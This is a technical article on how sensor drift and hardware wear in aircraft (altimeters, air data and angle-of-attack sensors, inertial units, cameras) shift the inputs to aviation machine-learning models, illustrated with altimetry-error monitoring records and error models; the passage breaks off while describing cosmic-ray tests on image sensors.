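# Sensor Ageing and Hardware Wear as Sources of Distribution Shift in Aviation AI

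## What a deployed model receives, and what ageing can change

Aircraft instruments and machinery change with age. A pressure sensor starts to read slightly high, a camera accumulates damaged pixels, and an engine has to run hotter to produce the same thrust. Sensor drift is a slow change in the relation between a physical quantity and the sensor's reading of it. Hardware wear is the physical deterioration of an engine, battery, actuator or airframe, and it changes the readings of sensors that still work correctly. Maintenance engineers have long managed both.

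A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, come from fitting many examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. Those examples come from sensors and machines in a particular condition. An airliner may fly for twenty-five years or more, and over that time the condition changes while the weights stay the same. Distribution shift is the resulting difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in service. Most long-term measurements of ageing come from conventional avionics and engine monitoring, so the effect of ageing on a machine-learning model usually has to be inferred from them.

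### Where aviation uses machine learning

In 2026 most of the machine learning in commercial aviation runs on the ground. Airlines use it for flight planning, maintenance and inspection, and keep it away from flight-critical decisions, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation*. Of these uses, predictive maintenance depends most directly on ageing sensors. Its models search years of records for early signs of deterioration, such as a slight rise in engine vibration or a gradual change in hydraulic pressure. These signs would not trigger action on their own, but they become informative when compared with the histories of similar aircraft. Sensor drift is also small and gradual, so the pressure trend alone is not enough to tell a worn pump from a drifting pressure sensor.

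The engine maker GE Aerospace tracks how airlines run their engines and orders parts before an engine reaches the workshop. The company says this forecasting cuts turnaround by about five days, Rediff's *How GE Aerospace AI Is Revolutionising Aircraft Engine Maintenance* (2026) reports. Its maintenance analytics combine visual inspection, AI and physics-based calculation, according to NDTV's *Sky Is Next Mobility Frontier, And Smarter Engines Are Reshaping Aviation*. A wrong estimate would mostly cost money, because an engine would be removed too early or an unneeded part ordered.

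Machine learning systems that use cameras are being developed for tasks closer to flying the aircraft. PilotEye, from the Zurich company Daedalean, detects gliders, birds and other traffic and alerts the pilot. It was still going through certification when AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* described it in 2025. Daedalean trains the neural network in its laboratories and then freezes it, so the same input always produces the same output. Airbus is researching a landing aid, the Vision Landing Application, which uses cameras on the aircraft to identify the runway's visual references in real time. According to Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas*, it would probably be used at remote airfields with little ground equipment and in places where satellite navigation is degraded or jammed.

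Models also serve, mostly in research, as virtual sensors, which estimate a quantity in place of a physical instrument. For example, a neural network can estimate the angle at which air meets the wing from accelerations, rotation rates, control positions and airspeed. Ageing in any instrument that supplies these inputs affects the estimate, even though the virtual sensor has no probe of its own to wear out.

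### From the physical quantity to the model's input

Exhaust gas temperature is widely used in engine monitoring, and it reaches a model in a typical way. A thermocouple, a junction of two different metals, sits in the hot gas and serves as the transducer, the part that converts a physical quantity (here temperature) into an electrical one (voltage). The common type K produces about 25 millivolts at 600 °C. Over thousands of hours, heat slowly alters the thermocouple's alloys, which changes the voltage it produces at a given temperature.

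The digitiser compares that voltage with an internal reference voltage and outputs a whole number. The reference can also age, and if it drops by 0.5%, every number comes out about 0.5% too high. Software then looks the number up in a correction table, which converts it to degrees and removes the errors that engineers measured at calibration. If the thermocouple has changed since then, the table still applies the old curve.

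A filter then smooths the signal, usually by some form of averaging. Averaging 100 readings with independent random errors of 2 °C reduces the random error to 0.2 °C but leaves a constant error of 2 °C unchanged. A drifted signal therefore looks cleaner after filtering, but the drift remains.

After the filter, the data usually goes through more processing before it reaches the model. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, includes data cleanup, normalisation and feature computation in the "ML constituent", the package of hardware and software around one or more models. Feature computation can carry one sensor's error into another sensor's channel. For example, a simple version of a common correction adjusts exhaust temperature to a standard day by dividing it by the ratio of the measured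 inlet temperature to 288.15 K. If the inlet sensor reads 2 K high on a standard day, a corrected exhaust temperature that should be 873 K comes out about 6 K too low, even though the exhaust thermocouple is working correctly.

Normalisation rescales sensor readings, and any errors in them, before they reach the model. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, describes several methods in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, including subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If both constants are fixed from the training data, a 5 °C error in a quantity whose standard deviation was 10 °C becomes an error of 0.5 units. The paper also lists ways to prepare incomplete data sets, including filling gaps with the mean. If the software on the aircraft does the same, then when a sensor fails completely, the model receives the mean in place of its readings, and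 the input looks ordinary.

### The measurement equation

One equation covers most of what can go wrong along this path:

z(t) = (1 + s(t))x + b(t) + noise

Here x is the true physical quantity and z(t) is the reading that reaches the model at time t. The scale-factor error s(t) causes an error proportional to the quantity measured. The bias b(t) is a constant or slowly changing offset. Noise varies randomly from one reading to the next and averages to zero. With s = 0.005, b = 2 °C and no noise, a true temperature of 600 °C gives a reading of 605 °C.

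A single reading is not enough to tell the two errors apart. A bias of 5 °C alone would also give 605 °C, as would a scale-factor error of 0.83% alone. At a true 300 °C, the bias would give 305 °C and the scale-factor error 302.5 °C, so checking the sensor at two temperatures distinguishes them. The equation also applies to each pixel of a camera, with x as the light falling on that pixel. A hot pixel, which is permanently damaged and too bright, has a large b.

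New sensors also have errors, and training on their readings builds those errors into a model's weights. The model's accuracy in service depends more on how far s and b have moved since training than on how large they are. Replacing an old sensor can therefore cause a shift if the training data came from old sensors.

Wear changes x rather than s or b. The engine really is hotter, and the thermocouple measures the temperature correctly. Maintenance can also move x back. GE's foam wash, which removes dust and dirt from engines, can lower exhaust temperatures and improve compressor efficiency, the company told NDTV. A fall in recorded temperature might therefore come from a cleaner engine or from a thermocouple that has begun to read low, which would lead to opposite conclusions about the engine's health.

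### Ageing and other causes of bad input

Ageing can usually be distinguished from other causes of corrupted readings by its time course. As a sensor ages, s and b drift over months or years and do not recover until someone recalibrates or replaces the part. Sensors of the same type and age may drift in the same direction, producing a common-mode error that comparing redundant sensors does not reveal. In a sudden failure, the reading jumps, sticks at one value or disappears, often on only one channel. Engineers have long designed for such failures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that conventional certification already examines equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

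Weather affects sensors temporarily. Fog changes the light that reaches a camera, and ice in a pressure probe can produce a large error that disappears when the ice melts. Dirt on a lens is a borderline case because it builds up gradually, as ageing does, but can be washed off. AOPA notes that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and precipitation on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls. Deliberate interference, such as jamming satellite navigation or broadcasting false signals, tends to occur in particular places and at particular times, and an attacker can choose the error so that it passes the aircraft's checks. Errors from ageing are not chosen to pass those checks, but they can build up for years below an alarm threshold.

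An ageing processor can cause hardware faults, which are distinct from distribution shift. Worn transistors or failing memory cells can make the computer evaluate the model's function incorrectly, so that a correct input yields a wrong output. No check on the input data will find such a fault, because the input has not changed.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and why drift is both

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. Let z be the model's input at a given moment and y the correct answer, such as whether an engine needs inspection. Then p(z) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|z) describes how likely each answer is given the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the usual definitions. In covariate shift, p(z) changes but p(y|z) does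 not, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In concept shift, p(y|z) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. The paper's strict definition of concept shift also requires p(z) to stay fixed.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ, but a drifting sensor fits neither definition cleanly. In the simplest case, the sensor has a bias but no noise, so z = x + b. Suppose also that the correct answer depends only on the true state, y = g(x), and that the bias is zero during training.

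- In training z = x, so the correct answer to a reading z is g(z).
- In service x = z − b, so the correct answer to the same reading is g(z − b).
- The readings themselves have moved as well. If true values follow a density p₀, readings followed p₀(z) in training and follow p₀(z − b) in service.

Both p(z) and p(y|z) have changed, although the engine and the physics have not. Suppose the model should raise an alert whenever the true temperature exceeds 900 °C, and the sensor now reads 10 °C high. In training, a reading of 905 °C always required an alert, but in service it corresponds to a true temperature of 895 °C and requires none. The change affects only readings near the threshold. A reading of 700 °C requires no alert under either relation, because g is flat there.

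Growing noise also changes the right response to a given reading, even when the average error stays at zero. If true values and noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 °C and 2 °C, the best estimate of the true value lies 96% of the way from the long-run mean to the reading. If the noise grows to 5 °C, the best estimate lies only 80% of the way.

Importance weighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift, does not repair drift. Engineers give each training example the weight p_service(z)/p_train(z), so that examples resembling the new data count for more, and fit the model again. But every training example with a reading of 905 °C is still labelled "alert", and the weighting only makes the model fit that outdated pairing more closely. If the original model already matched g everywhere, refitting produces the same model with the same error. Subtracting a good estimate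 of b from the reading would restore both p(z) and p(y|z), but b cannot be estimated from the unlabelled readings alone, because a sensor that reads 10 °C high and a fleet that runs 10 °C hotter look identical in those readings.

Hodge and colleagues nonetheless classify sensor faults as covariate shift. Their examples are blurred cameras, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate more, and a software mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The temperature example contradicts their own definition. Fahrenheit is Celsius with s = 0.8 and b = 32, so for a model trained on Celsius, a reading of 50 used to correspond to 50 °C and now corresponds to 10 °C, which changes p(y|z) greatly. Blur fits covariate shift better, because a heavily blurred image may resemble nothing in the training set, in which case the model has learned no pairing that the blur could make wrong. But calling a camera fault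 covariate shift can still be misleading. AOPA reports that PilotEye's network can identify objects from just a few pixels, and for any detector that works at that scale, a bright dot might be a distant aircraft in the training images and a damaged pixel ten years later.

Wear can produce either kind of shift. If an engine runs hotter but temperature still relates to the correct answer in the same way, only p(z) changes. If the model infers thrust from temperature, and a worn engine must run hotter to produce the same thrust, p(y|z) changes too.

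### The operational design domain

Aviation regulators address the same problem by limiting how a model is used. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions, including input ranges, in which a model is meant to work. Kaakai and colleagues derive it from the operating conditions of the whole aircraft, which designers then divide among its systems and refine for each. They sort its parameters into three groups: environmental, such as weather; operational, such as altitude and speed; and system health. The health parameters define whether the system must work only when everything is in order, or must also cope with deterioration over time and failed sensors. EASA's concept paper adds that an ODD can include sensor characteristics, such as a camera's brightness and contrast or the blur that vibration causes.

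So the framework can cover ageing, but only if the developer writes it in. Werner and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, found that developers had no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposed a tabular language for doing so.

Ageing can go undetected if the ODD leaves it out. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model used during take-off. The constituent that contains the model accepts speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, but they restrict the model itself to altitudes above sea level because there is too little training data below it. A range check catches outliers, which fall outside the limits. Two of their other categories are harder to catch because they lie inside the stated domain. An "inlier" is a wrong value produced by an error in data handling, as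 when 20,000 feet becomes 2,000. A "novelty" is data that would have fallen outside the domain if the developers had included one more parameter.

Drift resembles both. The drifted value is wrong but ordinary, like an inlier, and the missing parameter is the sensor's condition. In its safety assessment, EASA expects a model to perform at its specified level whenever its input lies within the ODD, and treats sensor limitations and failures as possible causes of input outside it. But a slow bias can leave the input well within the ODD. An altimeter that reads 200 feet too high at 5,000 feet gives 5,200, far inside the limits of the take-off example, so a range check on altitude will pass it on every flight.

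## How altitude, airspeed and inertial sensors drift over years

Evidence of drift is unusually good for altimeters because ground stations have measured their errors for more than twenty years. These altimeters are conventional avionics, so any effect of drift on a machine-learning model has to be inferred.

### An assumption of stability

A pressure altimeter measures static pressure, the pressure of the undisturbed outside air, through small holes in the fuselage called static ports. A computer uses a standard table to convert that pressure to a pressure altitude. Flight levels are steps of pressure altitude, so flight level 350 (FL350) means 35,000 feet. In cruise every aircraft uses the same table, so a change in the weather raises or lowers them all together and barely changes the vertical gaps between them. Altimetry system error is the difference between the pressure altitude an aircraft's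 system reports and the true pressure altitude where it is flying. Neighbouring aircraft do not share this error, so it can reduce the gap between them by its full amount.

In 2002 Europe cut the vertical gap between high-level aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000, a change known as reduced vertical separation. The international limit on altimetry system error is 245 feet. Two aircraft one level apart would pass 510 feet apart if each were off by that much towards the other. According to *Altimetry System Error* (2024), an article on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, engineers originally assumed that an aircraft's error stayed constant over time and that regular maintenance checks would catch any large one. Once an aircraft had shown that it complied, they expected to measure it again only if its configuration changed.

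Pilots and controllers cannot see the error for themselves. The autopilot holds the altimeter's reading, and the transponder sends the same reading to air traffic control and to the collision-avoidance systems of other aircraft. The error therefore passes unnoticed by all of them, according to a EUROCONTROL statement on the page for the FAA's *2023 Altimetry System Error (ASE) Technical Interchange Event* (2023). (EUROCONTROL is the intergovernmental body that supports European air traffic management, and the FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration.)

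The same feedback affects any data set built from flight records. If the altimeter drifts, the autopilot holds the reading at 35,000 feet by changing the aircraft's true altitude. The recorded cruise altitudes look the same as before, so in the notation of the previous section, p(z) stays almost fixed while p(y|z) shifts. A model that receives only the recorded altitude could not tell from it whether the altimeter was old or new.

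### Measuring the error from the ground

*EUR RMA HMU Infrastructure and ASE Examples* (Lewis, 2016) describes the three height-monitoring units that EUROCONTROL ran at Nattenheim in Germany, at Geneva and at Linz in Austria. Each unit had five receivers, spread over the countryside, that picked up the signals aircraft transponders already send. The system calculates an aircraft's three-dimensional position once a second from the small differences in when a signal reaches each receiver. It synchronises its clocks to within about 10 nanoseconds, in which light travels 3 metres.

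That gives a height in ordinary feet. To compare it with a flight level, the unit needs the height of that level on the day, which depends on the weather. A forecast for Nattenheim dated 2 June 2016 put FL350 at 35,640 feet at the north-western corner of the area and at 35,477 feet at the south-eastern corner, about 260 km away. Without the correction, an aircraft holding its flight level from the first corner to the second would seem to have lost 163 feet.

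Two subtractions then isolate the altimeter's share of the height error. Suppose an aircraft cleared to fly at FL350 passes the north-western corner at a measured 35,520 feet while its transponder reports 35,025 feet.

- The total vertical error is 35,520 − 35,640 = −120 feet.
- The deviation that the crew and autopilot can see is 35,025 − 35,000 = +25 feet.
- The altimetry system error is −120 − 25 = −145 feet.

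In this convention, a negative error means the aircraft is flying lower than its altimeter shows. Because the reading is too high, the same error is a positive bias in the measurement equation, b = +145 feet.

Lewis lists the method's weaknesses. Accuracy varies across the coverage area, weather data gets worse when the weather is unstable, and the tracking software can miss a sudden manoeuvre. Staff therefore check every large result by hand.

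### Drift, sawteeth, jumps and splits

Airliners pass over the same places repeatedly, so the units built up histories for many hundreds of airframes. Some histories were consistent with the original assumption. For example, one aircraft in SKYbrary's article stayed between +40 and −50 feet throughout. Many other aircraft drifted at a roughly constant rate, and in some cases the drift was common to the aircraft type rather than specific to one airframe.

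Lewis's charts show several other patterns. In sawtooth drift, the error builds up, falls back and builds up again, as it would if a workshop periodically recalibrated or replaced a part. Some aircraft jump from one level of error to another. In others, the errors form two bands, one for each of the aircraft's two main altimeter systems. SKYbrary reports that differences of more than 100 feet between the captain's and first officer's systems were not uncommon.

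When an aircraft's two systems disagree, the bias in the recordings can alternate from flight to flight, depending on which system the crew has selected. A model trained on those recordings could learn the alternation as a real difference between flights. Comparing the two systems reveals the disagreement, but it would miss a common-mode error, such as a drift that a whole type shares.

### Ten years of one series

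For one series Lewis gives a figure for each year:

| Year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (ft) | −70 | −97 | −100 | −111 | −120 | −130 | −136 | −143 | −154 | −161 |

The error grew by 91 feet in nine years, or about 10 feet a year. It grew by 27 feet in the first year, then by a steady 8 feet a year from 2002 to 2010, adding another 64 feet. By 2010 it had reached about two-thirds of the 245-foot limit. At 8 feet a year, it would have grown the remaining 84 feet by about 2020 if nobody had intervened.

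Lewis labels the chart only "Op B Type B", for an anonymous operator and aircraft type, and uses the same label on other charts with different histories. The figures might be yearly averages for one aircraft or for a group. For one aircraft, the straight line would mean that a component deteriorated at a nearly constant rate for a decade. A group average could look just as smooth if each aircraft drifted quickly for a few years, at different times, and then stopped. It would also hide the aircraft with the largest errors. If individual aircraft were scattered around −161 feet with a standard deviation of 40 feet, about one in fifty would already be beyond the limit.

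### Where the error comes from

Christmann (2025), in *Long-term monitoring of barometric altitude measurement performance*, describes how an Airbus A320 determines altitude from air pressure. Air data modules convert the pressure at the left and right static ports into electronic signals. A computer averages the two sides, applies a correction from a stored table, and then converts the corrected pressure to altitude. The correction depends mainly on Mach number, angle of attack and the position of the slats and flaps. A wrong altitude can therefore result from a wrong pressure or a wrong correction, as Dazet (2016) explains for Airbus in *Troubleshooting Altimetry System Errors*.

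The best-documented ageing mechanism is inside the pressure sensor. Thales's older modules used a piezoelectric sensor that measured pressure relative to a sealed vacuum cavity. In some units the vacuum slowly leaks, so the pressure in the cavity rises and the sensor under-reads the outside pressure. The computed altitude is then too high, and the autopilot descends to compensate. *Air Data Pressure sensor* (Verbeke and Bros) reports a mean drift of −0.9 hPa, equivalent to about 90 feet at 40,000 feet. Most of the drift happens in the first five years or so, and then it levels off. The data comes from modules that airlines had already removed as suspect, so it describes the drift of bad units and gives no rate for the fleet.

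A leak that levels off after five years does not easily explain a line that keeps falling for ten years in a single aircraft. It better explains a decline in a group average, where different sensors leak at different times. This is only a possibility, because Lewis does not identify the sensors in his series.

According to Verbeke and Bros, Thales's newer sensors, which use silicon chips, do not drift in this way. A loss of vacuum makes the module fail outright, so the fault is obvious instead of slow and hidden. Small calibration errors still occur, averaging −0.5 or +0.7 hPa in the affected units, but they are rare and unrelated to age.

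FAA data partly supports the manufacturer's account. Airbus told the agency that the A320-family aircraft with serial number 4795 was the last with the piezoelectric sensor. In the FAA's *A320 Update*, average errors are consistent above serial number 4300, at about 50 feet, but show several possible trends below it. The FAA attributes the gap between 4300 and 4795 either to its sample or to differing drift rates. Low serial numbers also belong to older airframes, so the comparison mixes the age of the aircraft with the design of the sensor. An A321, serial number 3712, provides clearer evidence. The FAA reported it for a large error in December 2016, and the error improved markedly after mechanics replaced the left and right modules the following month.

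Causes outside the sensor are more varied. SKYbrary's list includes damaged ports and probes, leaking pipes, poor paint near the static ports and waviness in the skin. One aircraft's altimetry error in the article grew from about −50 feet to beyond −150 feet in a year, then shrank after its operator replaced faulty pitot heads, the forward-facing probes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Stagliano (2025), in *Large ASE in the US*, adds corrosion, moisture, insects and the drift of electrical components in air data computers. In one of her cases, the readings from a business jet's two altimeter systems diverged over time until mechanics replaced both pitot tubes, whose shape no longer met requirements.

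Paint and skin around the static port affect the altimeter because air flows over them at high speed. At FL350 and Mach 0.78, the dynamic pressure, which comes from the aircraft's motion, is about 100 hPa. If a ripple or a ridge of paint changes the pressure at the port by 1% of that, the altimeter is wrong by about 90 feet. The error disappears when the aircraft is parked because the dynamic pressure is then zero.

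### Aircraft that pass on the ground

A ground test can miss a large error because it does not reproduce the airflow over the aircraft's skin, or the cold and loads of cruising flight. Mechanics seal a test set over the ports and apply known pressures, which checks the pipes, the sensors and the conversion to altitude.

FAA ground stations measured altimetry errors of −338, −206 and −218 feet on one aircraft in different regions, although it had passed its ground calibration checks. Only the largest error exceeds 245 feet, so the aircraft could have appeared compliant on a single pass over a station. Worn probes, structural deformation and changes to the surface near the static ports all contributed. *ASE Case Studies Highlighting the Importance of Compliance with the LTHM Requirement* (2025), by MAAR, one of Asia's height-monitoring agencies, recounts the case from an earlier FAA report.

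Airlines had similar trouble with A320s. On one United Airlines aircraft, the error remained after mechanics swapped the air data modules. They then found that the painted red stripes around the static ports were 0.012 inches (0.3 mm) thick, more than the repair manual allowed. Another operator spent months testing an aircraft whose altitude check, skin and modules were all within limits at first. It removed some modules with confirmed faults, but did not find a plastic plug in one of the static ports until it changed them all in April 2015. The port had been there since delivery, so this was an installation fault and not ageing, but routine checks had still missed it.

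Such cases are a small minority. The FAA's *A320 Large ASE Status Update* (2016), which reports both investigations, also describes how Airbus screened 318,263 measurements from 1,772 aircraft. Airbus set aside every aircraft that had stayed below 245 feet, then those whose 20-day average stayed below 200 feet, then those whose trend would bring them under 245 feet within six months, which left two aircraft. This is reassuring about collision risk but less so for a machine-learning model, because an aircraft that drifted from −50 to −190 feet would be set aside at the first step even though the model's input had moved by 140 feet.

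### The duty to monitor

In response to the evidence of drift, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made long-term monitoring compulsory from November 2010. The rule, as reproduced by Airservices Australia, requires an operator to have two aircraft of each type group monitored at least once every two years or every 1,000 flight hours per aircraft, whichever period is longer. An airliner flies 1,000 hours in a few months, so the two-year limit applies to airlines. An operator whose business jets each fly 300 hours a year has more than three years to meet the requirement.

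The two-year interval suits slow drift, since at 8 feet a year the error grows by only 16 feet between checks. It is much less suitable for fast drift. The aircraft that went from −50 to −150 feet in one year would have passed the limit within two years if the drift had continued at that rate. Checking two aircraft per type can reveal a drift that the whole type shares, but it provides little information about a worn probe on a third aircraft. Monitoring agencies therefore ask for more aircraft to be checked where the record is poor. According to SKYbrary, the requirement is 60% of an operator's fleet for types with unstable or scarce results, and up to 100% for types with no history.

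Compliance with monitoring is high but incomplete. NAARMO (2025), the FAA-run agency for North America, reported that at the end of May 2025, 493 airframes approved for reduced separation in Canada, Mexico and the United States had gone more than two years without monitoring. Of these, 388 were US aircraft outside commercial service.

### Monitoring by position broadcast

Agencies are now moving from ground units to the position reports that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). Each report contains both the pressure altitude and a height from satellite navigation. The FAA processes these reports for US airspace every day, so it measures most aircraft far more often than the rule requires.

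*Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Height Monitoring* (Falk, 2025) describes software that picks out level flight, divides it into five-minute samples and compares the satellite height at each point with the height of the flight level in a weather model. A model of the Earth's gravity field puts the two heights on the same reference level. The broadcasts give both altitudes only to the nearest 25 feet, and averaging over five minutes smooths out this rounding. The software drops any sample that has fewer than 60 points, poor satellite quality or a standard deviation above 30 feet. Some false errors remain. Falk shows one apparent change of 180 feet in 25 minutes, and traces other anomalies to a storm and, probably, to waves in the air over mountains.

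The method also has biases, which the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *Statistical Analysis of Altimetry System Error (ASE) Variation* (2023) measured. The agency took almost 94 million one-minute data points, collected over seven years from 2,525 aircraft with stable errors, and subtracted each aircraft's average. A perfect method would have left only random scatter, but the remainder varied by about ±20 feet with the date and between +20 and −30 feet with the hour of the day. In an extreme case, the combined effects could total 70 feet. The hourly error shrank close to the times for which the weather model issues its data, which suggests that the weather model is the source. The biases average out for an aircraft with many flights, but correcting them for one A320 with 69 minutes of data changed its estimated altimetry error from 57 feet to 44.

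The remainder of this bias, which complicates the study of ageing, rose by about 15 feet over the seven years, or 2 feet a year, a quarter of the rate in Lewis's series. The agency reasonably thinks the aircraft are unlikely to have caused this rise, because they were so varied. But the data alone cannot exclude that cause, since a slow drift common to all the aircraft would produce the same rise as drift in the external reference.

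Christmann tested whether an operator could monitor altitude error itself, using recorded flight data and an archive of past weather. He followed one A320 research aircraft over 25 flights from 2014 to 2020. The average error he estimated was within 25 feet of the value from a trailing cone, a pressure sensor towed behind the aircraft in undisturbed air. Estimates from single flights were much less reliable. On one flight, the estimated error changed by about 50 feet in an hour and a half, as much as six years of drift at 8 feet a year.

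In Europe the ground units are becoming obsolete. *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe* (Lewis, 2025) reports that Linz closed in 2025 and that Geneva was to follow in 2026, when a new ADS-B platform called SHERLOCK would become the main method. Nattenheim will remain for aircraft with older broadcasting equipment. In a first comparison of 4,883 tracks, the average difference between the two methods ranged from −6 to +11 feet, depending on the site and day. That is small compared with the limit but about as large as a year of drift, so a long record that spans the changeover could contain a step caused by the change of method rather than by the aircraft. In January 2026 EUROCONTROL was still seeking four years of weather data for both systems (*Provision of Geopotential Altitude Data in Support of Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring*, 2026).

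### Airspeed and angle of attack

Airspeed is calculated from the difference between pitot and static pressure, so drift in the static sensor also affects it, though only slightly. At FL350 and Mach 0.78, a static pressure reading that is 0.9 hPa low causes an altitude error of about 80 feet but raises the indicated airspeed, about 264 knots, by only 1 knot. At 140 knots near sea level, the same fault adds about 2 knots. A model that uses both channels would receive a substantial error in altitude and almost none in airspeed. Wear of the pitot probe affects the pitot pressure instead. Airspeed is harder than altitude to check against an independent source, because satellite navigation gives speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed by the wind.

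The angle of attack is the angle at which air meets the wing. Most airliners measure it with small vanes on the sides of the nose that turn to line up with the flow. An electrical sensor on each vane's shaft measures how far it has turned. Friction in the bearing can make a vane lag or stick, a knock can bend it, and an imprecise installation gives it a fixed offset. A vane in good condition is typically accurate to a few tenths of a degree. In cruise the angle is 2 or 3 degrees, so an error of half a degree is about a fifth of the reading.

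There appears to be no public record of drift in angle-of-attack vanes to match the one for altimeters. EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3* (2015) requires operators to replace Thales angle-of-attack sensors with certain part and serial numbers on Airbus aircraft. That suggests a problem with particular batches, and the directive gives no rate of ageing.

A vane error can also cause an altitude error, because the static-pressure correction uses the angle of attack. Dazet lists pitot and angle-of-attack faults among the causes of a wrong correction, so altitude may be wrong even when every static port and pressure sensor is working correctly. A virtual sensor trained to reproduce vane readings would also learn the vane's offset.

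### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

An inertial navigation unit calculates attitude, speed and position by summing rotation rates from gyroscopes and accelerations from accelerometers over time, so errors in these measurements accumulate. A gyroscope bias of 0.01 degrees per hour corresponds to a position error that grows by roughly 0.6 nautical miles per hour, since one degree of arc on the Earth's surface is 60 nautical miles. An uncorrected accelerometer bias of 0.1 mg (a ten-thousandth of gravity) produces a position error of about 44 metres after five minutes.

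Gyroscopes have several kinds of error, which behave differently over time. White noise in the measured rate averages out, but summing the rate to get an angle produces an error that grows with the square root of time, called angle random walk. Bias instability is a slow, irregular change in the bias over minutes or hours, and it limits how far averaging can reduce the error. In rate random walk, the bias takes small random steps that accumulate. Ageing can also make the bias drift steadily in one direction.

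The usual textbook figures are orders of magnitude, and products overlap between the grades:

| Grade | Typical use | Gyro bias instability | Angle random walk | Accelerometer bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Airliners | 0.01°/h or less | 0.001–0.005°/√h | 0.03–0.1 mg |
| Tactical | Larger drones | 0.1–10°/h | 0.05–0.2°/√h | 0.1–1 mg |
| Low-cost chip | Small drones | 5–100°/h | 0.2–1°/√h | 1–10 mg or more |

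Allan variance, which the physicist David Allan devised in the 1960s for atomic clocks, separates these errors using one long recording from a motionless sensor. The engineer cuts the recording into blocks of length τ, averages each block, and takes the difference between each average and the next. Half the mean square of those differences is the Allan variance:

σ²(τ) = ½ ⟨(ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²⟩

Here ȳₖ is the average of block k, and the angle brackets denote the mean over all neighbouring pairs. The engineer repeats this for many block lengths and plots σ against τ on logarithmic scales, where each kind of error has its own slope:

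- White noise gives σ = N/√τ, which falls with a slope of −½. N is the angle random walk.
- Bias instability gives a flat stretch at about 0.664B, where B is the figure in the table's third column.
- Rate random walk gives σ = K√(τ/3), which rises with a slope of +½.
- A steady ramp of R per hour gives σ = Rτ/√2, which rises with a slope of +1.

A navigation-grade gyroscope might have an angle random walk of N = 0.003°/√h and a bias instability of B = 0.003°/h. Its successive one-minute averages typically differ by about 0.023°/h, nearly all of which is noise. With averages over an hour or more, the noise fades and the Allan deviation approaches its floor of 0.002°/h.

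If ageing shifts the bias by 0.01°/h every year, the shift after one year is more than three times the sensor's quoted instability, but the bias changes by only about 0.0000011°/h each hour. In a 24-hour test, the longest block that still gives a tolerable estimate is around 2.4 hours, because the test then contains ten of them. At that length, the ramp contributes about a thousandth of the floor, and the plot looks the same as for a gyroscope that does not age. The ramp would reach the floor only with blocks of about 100 days, and a single comparison of two such blocks takes nearly seven months.

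A low bias instability on a data sheet is no evidence of stability over years, because the figure usually comes from hours of recording at a constant temperature. Two one-day tests a year apart would easily reveal long-term drift if the temperature and mounting were the same and switching the unit off and on did not change the bias by a similar amount. Manufacturers can also speed up ageing artificially. Verbeke and Bros report that Thales does this for its pressure sensors and compares the results with experience in service.

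On an airliner, part of the inertial drift never reaches the outputs. While the aircraft is parked before departure, the navigation unit estimates some of its errors using gravity and the Earth's rotation of about 15 degrees per hour as references. In flight, many systems also correct the inertial position with satellite data. The effect of ageing on a model therefore depends on which signal the model receives. In a standard turn of 3 degrees per second, or 10,800 degrees per hour, a bias of 0.01 degrees per hour is about one part in a million, so it would hardly affect a model that reads rotation rates directly. A model that relies on inertial position while satellite navigation is jammed would receive the full accumulated error.

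## How cameras age at altitude

Each of a camera's millions of pixels is a separate light sensor with its own s and b in the measurement equation. Natural radiation, which is far stronger at cruising altitude than on the ground, damages these pixels one at a time. The lens, the window in front of it and the camera's bracket also age, but those changes affect large parts of the image at once.

### How a neutron damages a pixel

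Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly protons, that come from the Sun and the rest of the galaxy. When they hit the upper atmosphere, they set off showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they pass easily through an aircraft's skin and a camera's housing.

A pixel collects the electrons that light frees in silicon. A fast neutron can knock a silicon atom out of place in the crystal, leaving a gap. Most of these gaps disappear, but about 2% remain, typically beside an impurity atom. Heat frees electrons more easily at such a defect than in perfect silicon, so the pixel fills with charge even in the dark and becomes a hot pixel.

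The size of the resulting error depends on the camera's settings. Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, fitted a straight line to one hot pixel's readings in complete darkness. As a fraction of full scale, the reading was about 0.10 + 1.86t, where t is the exposure time in seconds. The pixel therefore reads 12% of full scale at a hundredth of a second and is saturated at half a second. Raising the sensor's gain (ISO) also amplifies the error. Cameras usually lengthen the exposure and raise the gain in poor light, so a defect that is invisible on a midday approach may appear that night.

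### Sensors on a shelf, at sea and in the air

The best evidence that cosmic rays cause this ageing comes from experiments that an engineer ran from the basement of his house in Bree, Belgium. Theuwissen (2005), in *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors*, took dark images with each sensor, stored it or sent it somewhere for weeks, and then compared new dark images with the old ones pixel by pixel. The sensors were CCDs, an older type that moves charge across the chip before measuring it. (Most cameras now use CMOS sensors, which have amplifying transistors in each pixel.)

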